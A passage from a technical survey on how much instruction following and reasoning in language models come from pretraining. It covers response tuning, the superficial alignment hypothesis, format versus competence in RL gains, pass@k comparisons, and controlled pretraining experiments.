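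Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote the change by hand. Their adapter gives each possible next token w a score r(w), which depends on the response so far, and the combined model uses

p(w) ∝ p_base(w)·exp(r(w)).

This is the same kind of reweighting as the optimum under a penalty for drift, applied to one token at a time. There are three rules:

1. The score of the token that ends the response starts at zero and rises by 15 over 250 tokens. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies that token's weight by about 400.
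2. Fifteen tokens get a fixed score. The symbols that make up the role markers get −4, and words with which the base model tended to avoid answering, such as "I" and "should", get −5 or −6. List markers, line breaks and exclamation marks get +1.
3. Every token that has already appeared gets −1.5.

With these rules and no training, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version. Its win rate fell to 10.4% without the rule about endings, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fixed token scores. None of the rules refers to the content of the request, so the base model must supply whatever links the answers to the requests.

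Hewitt doubts that fine-tuned models learn these particular rules, and calls the adapter a constructive proof that some simple change is enough. The team chose the scores by trial on a separate set of 56 requests, so the rules contain some human knowledge about what a good response looks like. Two of the rules correct faults that have little to do with understanding requests. The base model didn't stop at the right point, and it tended to repeat the markers of a template that may never have appeared in its pretraining data.

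### A second study, with refusals

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently developed response tuning and tested it on four newer models, training each on the responses from three datasets. Human raters judged answers to 805 requests and, averaged over the datasets, accepted 84% of those from the response-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 90% of those from the response-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The two models won about 38% and 40% of comparisons with instruction-tuned versions, slightly less than in the earlier experiment. Gemma-2-9B was also pretrained on four times as much data as Gemma-2-2B, so its higher scores could be due to size, data or both.

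The refusal experiment was a harder test. An and colleagues tuned models on 1,000 ordinary responses plus 100, 200 or 500 refusals, leaving out the dangerous requests that the refusals answered. Each refusal explained the safety policy behind it. The tuned models refused dangerous requests far more often than models trained without refusals. They came close to the rate of models trained on both the requests and the responses, but needed more examples. They didn't refuse many more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. So the models could match a kind of response to a kind of request without seeing any matched pairs. They had some help, because a refusal that explains its policy also indicates what the request was about.

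Paired data made a clearer difference when a request included exact requirements. On InFoBench, which scores each requirement in a request separately, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of requirements after instruction tuning and 69% after response tuning, while Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. One request asked for physics questions, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas. This may not bother a human reader, but a program that extracts answers from a fixed position would return nothing. A model can therefore have a strong tendency to answer requests but be less able to follow a required format.

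Neither kind of tuning improved arithmetic. With eight worked examples in the prompt, untuned Llama-3.1-8B solved 55.7% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 51.0% after instruction tuning on Alpaca and 43.6% after response tuning. For Gemma-2-9B, all three scores were between 66% and 70%.

An and colleagues also removed the requests from URIAL, which left a prompt with four example responses, one of them a refusal. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B did about as well with this prompt as with the complete one. A template with no examples produced relevant but much worse answers. The experiment changed no weights, so fine-tuning can't explain the result, but the prompt still shows the model what a response should look like.

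### Is alignment superficial?

Zhou and colleagues generalized from LIMA to the superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining and later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If this were also true of reinforcement learning, every gain would come from teaching the model to use the right format or from making its existing abilities easier to reach.

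*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports evidence against the claim that fine-tuning teaches a model only style and format. Its experiments fine-tuned models on increasing numbers of examples and classified their mistakes by type. Style and format improved with just 100 examples, but the responses still had wrong answers. Reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. For Llama-3 8B, the total number of mistakes correlated very closely with the number of reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 on mathematics and 0.99 on questions that need several facts) and less closely with the number of format errors (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations add little, because 0.93 is also high and reasoning errors presumably make up much of the total. The different speeds of improvement are better evidence that format takes few examples to learn but isn't all that fine-tuning teaches.

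*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) describes similarly different roles for fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning that follows it. In its experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a little fine-tuning was enough to teach the model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning. The paper suggests that larger models may need even less fine-tuning, but its experiments used only this small model.

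Another complaint is that "superficial" has no precise meaning, so almost any result can count for or against the hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) addresses this by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it, where the program may call the pretrained model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to the model makes this program much shorter. A prompt, a small weight update and a set of training examples are all ways of writing such a program, so the definition covers evidence that researchers had treated as unrelated.

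The paper estimated these program lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following with three models. Programs of a few kilobytes were enough for pretrained models to achieve strong performance on these tasks. Across training checkpoints, though, strong performance after pretraining often required megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. The estimates are upper limits, because an experiment can find a program that works but can't prove that no shorter one exists.

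This definition makes the hypothesis defensible, partly by weakening it. Few people would call adding a gigabyte of instructions to a model a superficial change. The definition's distinction between having an ability and being able to reach it easily is still useful for reinforcement learning.

### Where the prior comes from

Pretraining data contain many answered requests that were not written for a language model. An and colleagues suggest that models could learn the pattern from sources such as Stack Exchange question-and-answer threads, which are common in pretraining corpora. Models could also learn it from interviews, help forums and exam papers with solutions. LIMA took some of its examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, so response tuning on LIMA partly reinforces patterns from the kinds of pages a base model has probably already seen.

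Developers also add instruction data on purpose, which makes a base model's willingness to answer much less surprising. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no assurance Meta had kept such data out of Llama-2-7B, so they included OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not intentionally added any. Response tuning worked about equally well on both models, so deliberately added instruction data doesn't seem necessary for the effect. Chatbot answers copied onto ordinary web pages may still have been in OLMo's corpus, as they were in DeepSeek-V3-Base's.

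Olmo 3 doesn't offer the same control, because its mid-training included around 6 billion tokens of instruction data. Even if every LIMA example were 2,000 tokens long, the whole set would come to about 2 million tokens, or one three-thousandth as much. If Olmo 3 Base answers a request, it may do so directly because it was trained on requests and answers, in which case calling it untuned would be misleading.

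The published data make this possible to check. When a model's training data are closed, outsiders don't know how much instruction data the developer used, how late in training it came or which template it had. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models, for example, answer mathematics questions even without a template, and a researcher who can't search their training data can only guess why. The template matters most for reinforcement learning, since a model trained on thousands of boxed answers will start out much better at producing that format than one trained on the same solutions without boxes.

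### Assistant features inside base models

Researchers have also looked for the assistant role in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in these activations that separates the usual assistant from other characters a model can play. To see whether this direction exists before post-training, the experimenters extracted it from the fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the corresponding base models. Because base models aren't trained to take turns, the experimenters had them complete the beginning of a self-description that gave no details about the speaker.

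Pushing the activations towards the assistant made both base models more likely to continue text as a helpful kind of person. Mentions of a spiritual or religious purpose fell significantly. The paper concludes that fine-tuning builds the assistant mostly from helpful human characters already present in the base model, and later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

A direction from one version has a meaningful effect in the other, which is some evidence that the two versions share a representation. But this doesn't show that a base model uses the direction when it reads an ordinary request, because the experimenters added the direction themselves and measured how the models described a character rather than how often the models answered questions.

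Some abilities seem to appear only after post-training. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, but not base models, can recognise when they are generating the text themselves. It also cites earlier work in which some post-trained models, but not base models, could identify their own writing later. The paper interprets this as recognition of the assistant character that post-training mainly shapes. A base model may contain the parts of an assistant but have no settled default character, which would fit the way it answers one request and continues the next as a forum thread.

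### Ranked highly but rarely sampled

The ranking test compares answers only with other answers, so it doesn't measure how likely a model is to answer at all. If both kinds of answer in the tiramisu example were a million times rarer, the model would pass the ranking test just as easily, but only about one in 12.5 million GRPO groups of eight would contain an answer.

Fine-tuning can create the behaviour it is supposed to uncover. Hewitt and colleagues used only 1,030 examples but repeated them up to 20 times, and An and colleagues went through as many as 52,000 responses ten times. The tuned model's success rate therefore can't be used as the base model's rate at the start of reinforcement learning. Training on random rewards to test a checkpoint has a similar problem, because it also changes the weights.

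A better control would be to apply the same tuning to a model whose pretraining data contained no requests paired with answers. If that model also learned to answer, then general knowledge of language and a little practice at writing responses would be enough to explain the results. Both teams worked with models that other groups had already trained, so they couldn't make this comparison.

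## Released models compared before and after reinforcement learning

Many teams have released models they trained with reinforcement learning from public base models. Anyone can test both models on the same questions and compare their scores without training anything. The trained model usually scores higher, but some of the increase may come from where it writes its answers, and the base model may solve many of the same problems given several hundred attempts.

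### Scoring the same outputs with two extractors

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the gain after reinforcement learning comes from where a model puts its answer. On a test question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The version trained by SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO to a range of base models, put the letter B in a box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that reads only boxes marks only the trained model correct.

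Lyu's method is to store the outputs of both models and score them twice. A harness extractor, h, comes from public evaluation or training code. A fixed extractor, ω, which Lyu wrote, accepts an explicitly stated answer either in a box or in the text, by the same rules for both models. If it finds no answer, the response counts as wrong. Writing acc(M, e) for the accuracy of model M when extractor e reads its outputs, the definitions are:

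- reported gain: g_rep = acc(RL, h) − acc(base, h)
- fixed-extractor gain: g_fix = acc(RL, ω) − acc(base, ω)
- format gain: D = g_rep − g_fix
- format share: D / g_rep

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, training raised accuracy by 30.6 points as measured with the box-only extractor. With the fixed extractor, the gain on the same outputs was 9.8 points. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the gain measured with the box-only extractor.

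Even the 9.8-point gain is probably an overestimate. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's outputs, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the extractor from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math code found the right letter, usually because the base model had written out the whole option on its own line. Scoring the same outputs with that extractor gives a gain of only 1.0 point, and scoring them with OpenAI's simple-evals extractor, which looks for a line of the form "Answer: X", gives a loss of 1.8 points.

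### The pooled result

Lyu repeated the measurement on ARC-Challenge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the mathematics that the models had trained on. One prompt asked for the answer as a letter in a box, and the other added no format request. A comparison consists of one pair of models on one benchmark, with one prompt and one harness extractor. Lyu kept the comparisons that met two conditions:

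- The reported gain was clearly positive, with a lower 95% confidence bound of at least 2 points.
- The fixed extractor could read 50% or more of the responses from both models, and its success rates on the two differed by no more than 20 points.

This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. The pooled format share is ΣD / Σg_rep, which gives little weight to comparisons with small gains.

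The average gain was 22.5 points when measured with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The format share, meaning the fraction of the larger gain that disappeared with the fixed extractor, was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). It disappeared because the models had changed where they wrote their answers. In a slightly larger set of model pairs, 27% of the base models' readable responses contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. Asking for the box reduced the format share only from 86% to 79%, because the base models still used it less often than the trained ones.

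Since Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules could have produced the result. To check this, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses without telling them which model had written each one or what the right answer was. A third model settled their disagreements. The readers found the same letter as the fixed extractor in 98.6% of the cases where it had found one. They also found answers that it had missed, and these were more often correct for the trained models. The format share was 77% when scored by their readings. The sample was too small to show whether this differs from 82%, and no person has checked the readings.

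### Where the format gain is small

These percentages don't apply to the gains that developers have published. Lyu generated the outputs with prompts written for the audit, and applied box-reading extractors to benchmarks they aren't used for in their own repositories. SimpleRL-Zoo's published evaluation used a script that also reads letters in the text. The extractor in Lyu's set that does this gave a format share of 56%, compared with about 84% for the two that read only boxes. Still, at least 13 of the 17 published multiple-choice results that Lyu surveyed came from an extractor reading generated text, so those could also include a format gain.

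On the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed 96–97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read. The format gain for box-only extractors was close to zero because training had little room to increase boxing. Lyu's data don't show whether the large format gains elsewhere depend on the subject or on the multiple-choice form, because the results on the other benchmarks were too unstable.

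A larger pair also behaved differently. DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-32B with a GRPO variant called DAPO, had a format share of 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked to, and the trained model rarely boxed answers when not asked. Lyu had declared before generating these outputs that a share below 40% would limit the main finding to models of 7B and below. With only one such pair, the difference could come from size, the training recipe or the base model.

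The format share also leaves out a change that matters for the instruction-following prior. In a pilot on MMLU with a different prompt, a harness extractor reported a gain of 18.0 points for one of the 7B pairs, and the fixed extractor found 12.4, which makes the format share only 31%. But the base model had given no readable answer in 45% of its responses, compared with 24% for the trained model. Where the fixed extractor could read an answer, the two models were right 55.8% and 56.7% of the time. So nearly all of the remaining 12.4 points came from giving an answer at all, and task competence hardly changed. (The pilot cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, so some of the missing answers may have been unfinished reasoning.)

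### Base models scored too low

A gain can also look too large because the researchers measured the base model badly. In their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, several of which reported improvements with random rewards or no external reward. In most of the seven, the model's score before training was well below the Qwen team's official number, and in several, even the trained model scored below a correctly measured baseline. Chandak and colleagues argue that better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could produce much of the improvement without changing any weights.

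An official score isn't always the right baseline, because it may come from a prompt with worked examples. Such a prompt helps show what mathematics a model can do, but the low score under the training prompt shows what reinforcement learning will start from. The difference between that low score and the trained model's score should not be mistaken for an improvement in reasoning when the base model was badly prompted.

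Lyu summarises several 2026 studies of the same problem. Du and colleagues tracked a model's internal features through their own training runs and found that training mainly strengthened features related to formatting, such as the marks around an answer. Accuracy rose far more under strict scoring, which counted only answers in the trained format, than under lenient scoring, and most of the gain that carried over from GSM8K to MATH-500 was in format. Chang and colleagues also found that most of the in-domain gain in strict accuracy came from closing the gap with lenient accuracy. These results seem to conflict with the near-zero format gain that Lyu found in mathematics. A likely explanation is that Lyu's base models already boxed their answers.

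Other groups changed the models or the prompts instead of the scoring. Wang and Heckel briefly trained every model, including the base models, with reinforcement learning on the benchmark's format and type of question. The gap between the fine-tuned models and their base models then largely disappeared. This result is hard to interpret because the extra training may have taught the base models more than format. Li et al. and Chilaka et al. controlled the prompt format and found that part of the gain remained.

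### When the base model gets more attempts

If a trained model answers more questions correctly, wherever it writes the answers, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems that the base model solved occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these possibilities using pass@k in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most of their mathematics comparisons used SimpleRL-Zoo models, which were trained with a reward for correct answers but none for format. Each base model got the same prompt as its trained successor, with no worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

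The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. As the number of attempts (k) increased, the base models overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

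Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. This table shows the percentages solved:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
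| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts slowly fell. That share fell more on the test problems, where most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps.

The crossover is not universal, even in these results. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and the model trained with one of them, Reinforce++, was still about half a point ahead of the base model at k = 256 on all three problem sets. That lead is too small to show that training added new abilities.

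Changes to the training recipe didn't remove the pattern. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. A small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. The formula for the optimum under such a penalty predicts no fall in pass@k, but a run that stops after a few hundred steps may be far from that optimum.

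In most of these pairs, training made success more frequent on problems that the base model could already solve, and made some other problems harder to solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities are an upper bound on what current RLVR produces, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. They also found that responses from a trained model had fairly high probability under its base model, which they take as a sign that the reasoning was already present in the base model, but that analysis used only two problems.

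Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested.

### What an unread answer does to pass@k

The format problem affects this comparison too. Yue and colleagues report that, without worked examples, their base models often produced unformatted or nonsensical responses, though enough sampling produced well-formatted ones. Suppose a base model solves a hard problem in 1% of its responses but puts the answer where the extractor can find it in only a tenth of those. Its measured success rate is 0.1%, so its chance of at least one measured success in 256 attempts is about 23%. If the extractor could find every answer, the chance would be 92%.

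Learning the format therefore explains part of the pattern in the pass@k curves. In the toy model, if training raises format competence and leaves task competence unchanged, the trained model starts ahead and the base model catches up as the number of attempts grows. But the base model never overtakes it, because the trained model's success probability is at least as high on every problem. If the curves cross, training must have made the model less likely to solve some problems.

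Unread answers therefore can't explain why the base models did better at large k, because reading them would raise the base models' curves and move the crossing to a smaller k. The correction may be minor for Qwen models on mathematics, since they often boxed their answers in Lyu's audit. It could be much larger for a base model that rarely uses the required format.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

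Lucky answers bias pass@k in the other direction. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Language models don't guess uniformly, but with this many attempts, a wrong argument can occasionally end in the right number.

Yue and colleagues expected this objection and read some of the solutions by hand. On GSM8K, they checked problems that a model answered correctly at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had 25 such problems, and at least one response reached the right answer by valid reasoning on 24 of them. For the trained model, this was true of 23 out of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes get right without writing out any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had valid reasoning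 for five of six problems (they left out a seventh as ambiguous), and the trained model for four of six. The curves also crossed on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests, although the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion by checking the reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the usual pass@k formula but counts a response only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct.

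Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less visible on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found valid solutions, and there was none on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes physics questions and free-form answers, while the trained model had practised only on mathematics with whole-number answers.

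Wen and colleagues had too many solutions to read by hand, so they used an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to judge whether the reasoning was accurate and complete. It judged each solution several times, and the results held whether a solution needed one favourable verdict to pass or all of them. Repetition doesn't remove a consistent bias, though, and a judge trained on long, explicit solutions may reject a base model's shorter ones for skipping steps. Wen and colleagues did check some of the hardest cases by hand and found that the base model often reached right answers by flawed reasoning.

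The two sets of hand checks don't directly contradict each other. Yue and colleagues used a 7B model on AIME and found that there was usually at least one valid solution to each problem, but they checked only six or seven problems per model. Wen and colleagues tested another pair of models and showed that correct answers can be a poor guide to correct reasoning. The crossover in mathematics may be partly luck in larger models and mostly real in smaller ones, but nobody has run both checks on the same pairs.

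### Why rewarding answers can improve reasoning

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can favour valid reasoning. Let c be the probability that a response reasons correctly, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the same chance for flawed reasoning. The average reward is

μ = cα + (1 − c)β.

With large groups and DeepSeek's version of GRPO, the average advantage is (1 − c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning and −c(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training therefore favours correct reasoning on average whenever α > β. With c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the two averages are about +1.46 and −0.36.

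These are only averages. A flawed response that reaches the right answer gets the same advantage as a valid one, and in this example such responses make up 31% of rewarded responses. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the share of right answers with valid reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, nearly all the answers to the easier training problems were right, but a substantial fraction of them still rested on flawed reasoning.

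The argument also doesn't show that the valid reasoning is new, because it describes only how training changes its frequency. A model that already reasoned correctly once in a thousand attempts would improve in the same way.

### Problems gained and lost after long training

Researchers at NVIDIA suspected that earlier studies had trained for too short a time and on too narrow a range of tasks. Their ProRL project (2025) started from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it for much longer, on logic puzzles and other tasks as well as mathematics. To keep the model exploring, they discarded groups of answers that all received the same reward, and they periodically replaced the reference copy of the model used in the drift penalty. They reported that the trained model solved problems that the starting model had never solved. According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers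 also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

Wu and colleagues, including four of the eight ProRL authors, tested the ProRL models with far more attempts. They compared results question by question rather than by total, counting a question as gained if only the trained model ever solved it and as lost if only the starting model did. Most of the mathematics tests allowed 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per question, and most of the others allowed 1,024 or more.

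| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but some of the differences could be due to chance. If training had left all the success probabilities unchanged, each question that switched would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 23 would then occur about one time in three, while one as uneven as 48 to 175 would practically never occur.

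The starting model solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions in the second row. ProRL failed to solve 6.8% of those, and it solved 5.7% of the 841 that the starting model had not. These rates are similar, so prolonged training lost more questions than it gained mainly because the starting model had solved about three times as many as it had missed.

The results varied a lot between tasks:

- On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL solved 96% of the puzzles in one attempt and the starting model solved 12%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them.
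- On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL was ahead in one attempt, 28% to 4%. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model was ahead, 40% to 30%.
- On three tasks, including the 20-vertex graph colouring described earlier, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried.

The last group is the best evidence for the ProRL team's claim, although the starting model also solved most of the 20-vertex puzzles eventually. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics, which fits the team's view that reinforcement learning can add more in areas where the starting model has had less practice. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can go beyond the base model, in this case using a curriculum. The earlier example of a rare two-step solution shows how that could work in principle.

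The losses may occur because training concentrates a model's answers. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each mathematics problem and measured the entropy of the final answers, which is low when most responses agree. After ProRL training, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%, and the entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. On a problem where most responses converge on a wrong answer, the right one may stop appearing. Reduced randomness in sampling doesn't seem to fully explain the losses, because when Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, the trained model still fell behind at large k.

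These models can't show what reinforcement learning does to an untuned base model. ProRL's starting model had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so it could already lay out an answer. The released models also differ in their data, algorithms and starting points, so it is hard to tell what caused a particular gain or loss.

In one comparison that avoids this problem, Wu and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of questions in two ways, by supervised fine-tuning and by DAPO. With a single attempt at each Minerva problem, the DAPO model solved 40.8% and the fine-tuned model 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned model gained 28 problems and lost 18, while the DAPO model gained 12 and lost 34. Across six mathematics benchmarks, fine-tuning never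 reduced the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts, while DAPO reduced it on four. Fine-tuning has an advantage here because it shows the model worked solutions that it might never have sampled.

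## Models pretrained on known data

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues point out in *Echo Chamber* (2025) that many studies of reinforcement learning start from Qwen models, whose pretraining data includes synthetic mathematics and code that Alibaba hasn't disclosed. If a Qwen model starts writing its solutions in a different style during reinforcement learning, outsiders can't tell whether it had already learned that style in pretraining.

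Researchers who pretrain their own model can look up what its pretraining data contained. They can also change one part of the corpus, keep the rest the same, and repeat the reinforcement learning. But pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small, with between about 1 million and 4 billion parameters.

### Three ways to write a solution

Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical documents. They mixed in up to three datasets of problems with solutions, all written by other language models:

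| Dataset | Problems with solutions | Form of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | A Python function, always with the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags, then a boxed answer |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | Ordinary prose, then a boxed answer |

Each problem and its solution went into the corpus as plain text, without a template. The function name and the tags later showed which dataset a model's output resembled.

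The team then trained the models on questions from GSM8K, mostly with PPO, and gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Their checker ran any code in the two Python formats and also read answers in prose, so a model couldn't improve its score just by switching to a format the checker could read. Switching to code could still help, because Python would then do the arithmetic.

A 150M model pretrained on all three datasets at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within one pass through the training questions, it was writing almost only TinyGSM-style functions, and its accuracy rose fastest during this change. Its pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

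With a tenfold stronger penalty for drift, the model still produced some prose solutions. Its single-attempt accuracy ended up about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable. With GRPO, the outputs also converged on one format, even under the stronger penalty, and training was less stable.

The team also tried expert iteration, which samples 64 solutions per problem, fine-tunes the base model on the correct ones, and repeats with new samples from the tuned model. Each round starts from the original base model. Expert iteration shifted the formats only slightly and gave lower accuracy than PPO. A model pretrained on eight passes of TinyGSM reached almost 60% on GSM8K with PPO but stayed below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration.

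### Which format takes over

With only two formats, the earlier formula for competing behaviours gives the push on the first one's logit as π₁π₂(r₁ − r₂), where π is a format's share of the outputs and r is its accuracy. The more accurate format should therefore increase its share, however rare it is at first.

One of the 150M models fits this prediction. After pretraining on TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, it wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Reinforcement learning still made it converge on the TinyGSM format, which was usually the most accurate for models of this size.

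When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the model started with a similar mixture of formats, and its TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. But this time the OpenMathInstruct1 format became dominant, and overall accuracy fell. The same thing happened with GRPO, so PPO alone can't be the cause.

The 1B model pretrained on all three datasets is another exception. Prose was its rarest format at the start and less accurate than TinyGSM, but it became the model's most common format. This model ended up more accurate than the 150M model with the same pretraining data. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better at reaching correct answers in prose, while a small one depends on simple code.

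The formula assumes each format's accuracy stays fixed, but in a real run it changes. If prose solutions improve faster than code during training, prose can overtake code even from a worse start. That could explain the 1B model, but it doesn't explain why a 150M model would move to a format that lowered its accuracy. The share and accuracy of each format before training are therefore not always enough to predict which one will take over.

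Whether a model converges on a single format may also depend on the tasks. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, reinforcement learning could teach a model to use different strategies from the pretraining data for different problems. GSM8K problems are similar enough that one solution format works for nearly all of them, so keeping several may add little reward.

### Improvement within a format

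Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a 150M model on TinyGSM alone, which gave it only one format to learn, and PPO still raised its accuracy. Its outputs became more uniform in small ways, such as the type of quotation mark around the comment that repeats the question. Among models pretrained on one, two, four or eight passes of TinyGSM, the one with eight gained the most from reinforcement learning.

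Gains on questions outside the training set are better evidence that more than style changed. Training on GSM8K questions raised the score of the 1B model pretrained on all three datasets from 33.4% to 43.8% on the harder MATH-500. Training it on MATH questions instead raised the score only to 39.2%. GSM8K training also raised its pass@64 on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 from 25.1% to 38.2%, although some of its pretraining data came from MATH, which may overlap with older AIME problems.

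The team asked GPT-4.5 to classify the mistakes that the 1B models made before training but not after. Most were misreadings of the question or errors in algebra and logic, and fewer were arithmetic errors. Before training, some outputs were also incomplete or began to repeat, so part of the gain came from finishing answers.

### Problems just beyond the pretraining data

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the difficulty of the problems as well as their form. They generated arithmetic word problems from graphs in which each quantity depends on others. For example, a problem might give the number of lions in a zoo and how many more elephants there are, with the total as the answer. They set the difficulty by the number of operations, and could turn the same graph into a story about a zoo, schools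 or a film festival.

The team trained 100M-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of such problems with step-by-step solutions. They counted a response as correct only if every required step and the final answer were right. The models had seen the expected form of a solution throughout pretraining, so their format competence was presumably close to 1 from the start. This makes the experiment useful for studying task competence separately from format competence.

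Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts per problem, the base model solved nearly all of these, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues then used GRPO to train the model on about 200,000 problems from one of four difficulty ranges.

On problems within the pretraining range, every version of the training raised pass@1 but not pass@128, which was already near its maximum. On longer problems, training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 as well, including in the range that the base model had almost never solved. Training on problems with 17 to 20 operations barely improved reward.

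Group sampling explains the failure on the hardest problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, only about 0.6% of groups of six attempts contain a success.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning fixed on problems with 11 to 14 operations and varied the share of relatively hard problems in the pretraining data. They define these as problems with 7 to 10 operations, though their list of data recipes says 8 to 10. The gain from reinforcement learning was largest when these problems made up 20% of the pretraining data, with pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations rising by more than 22 points.

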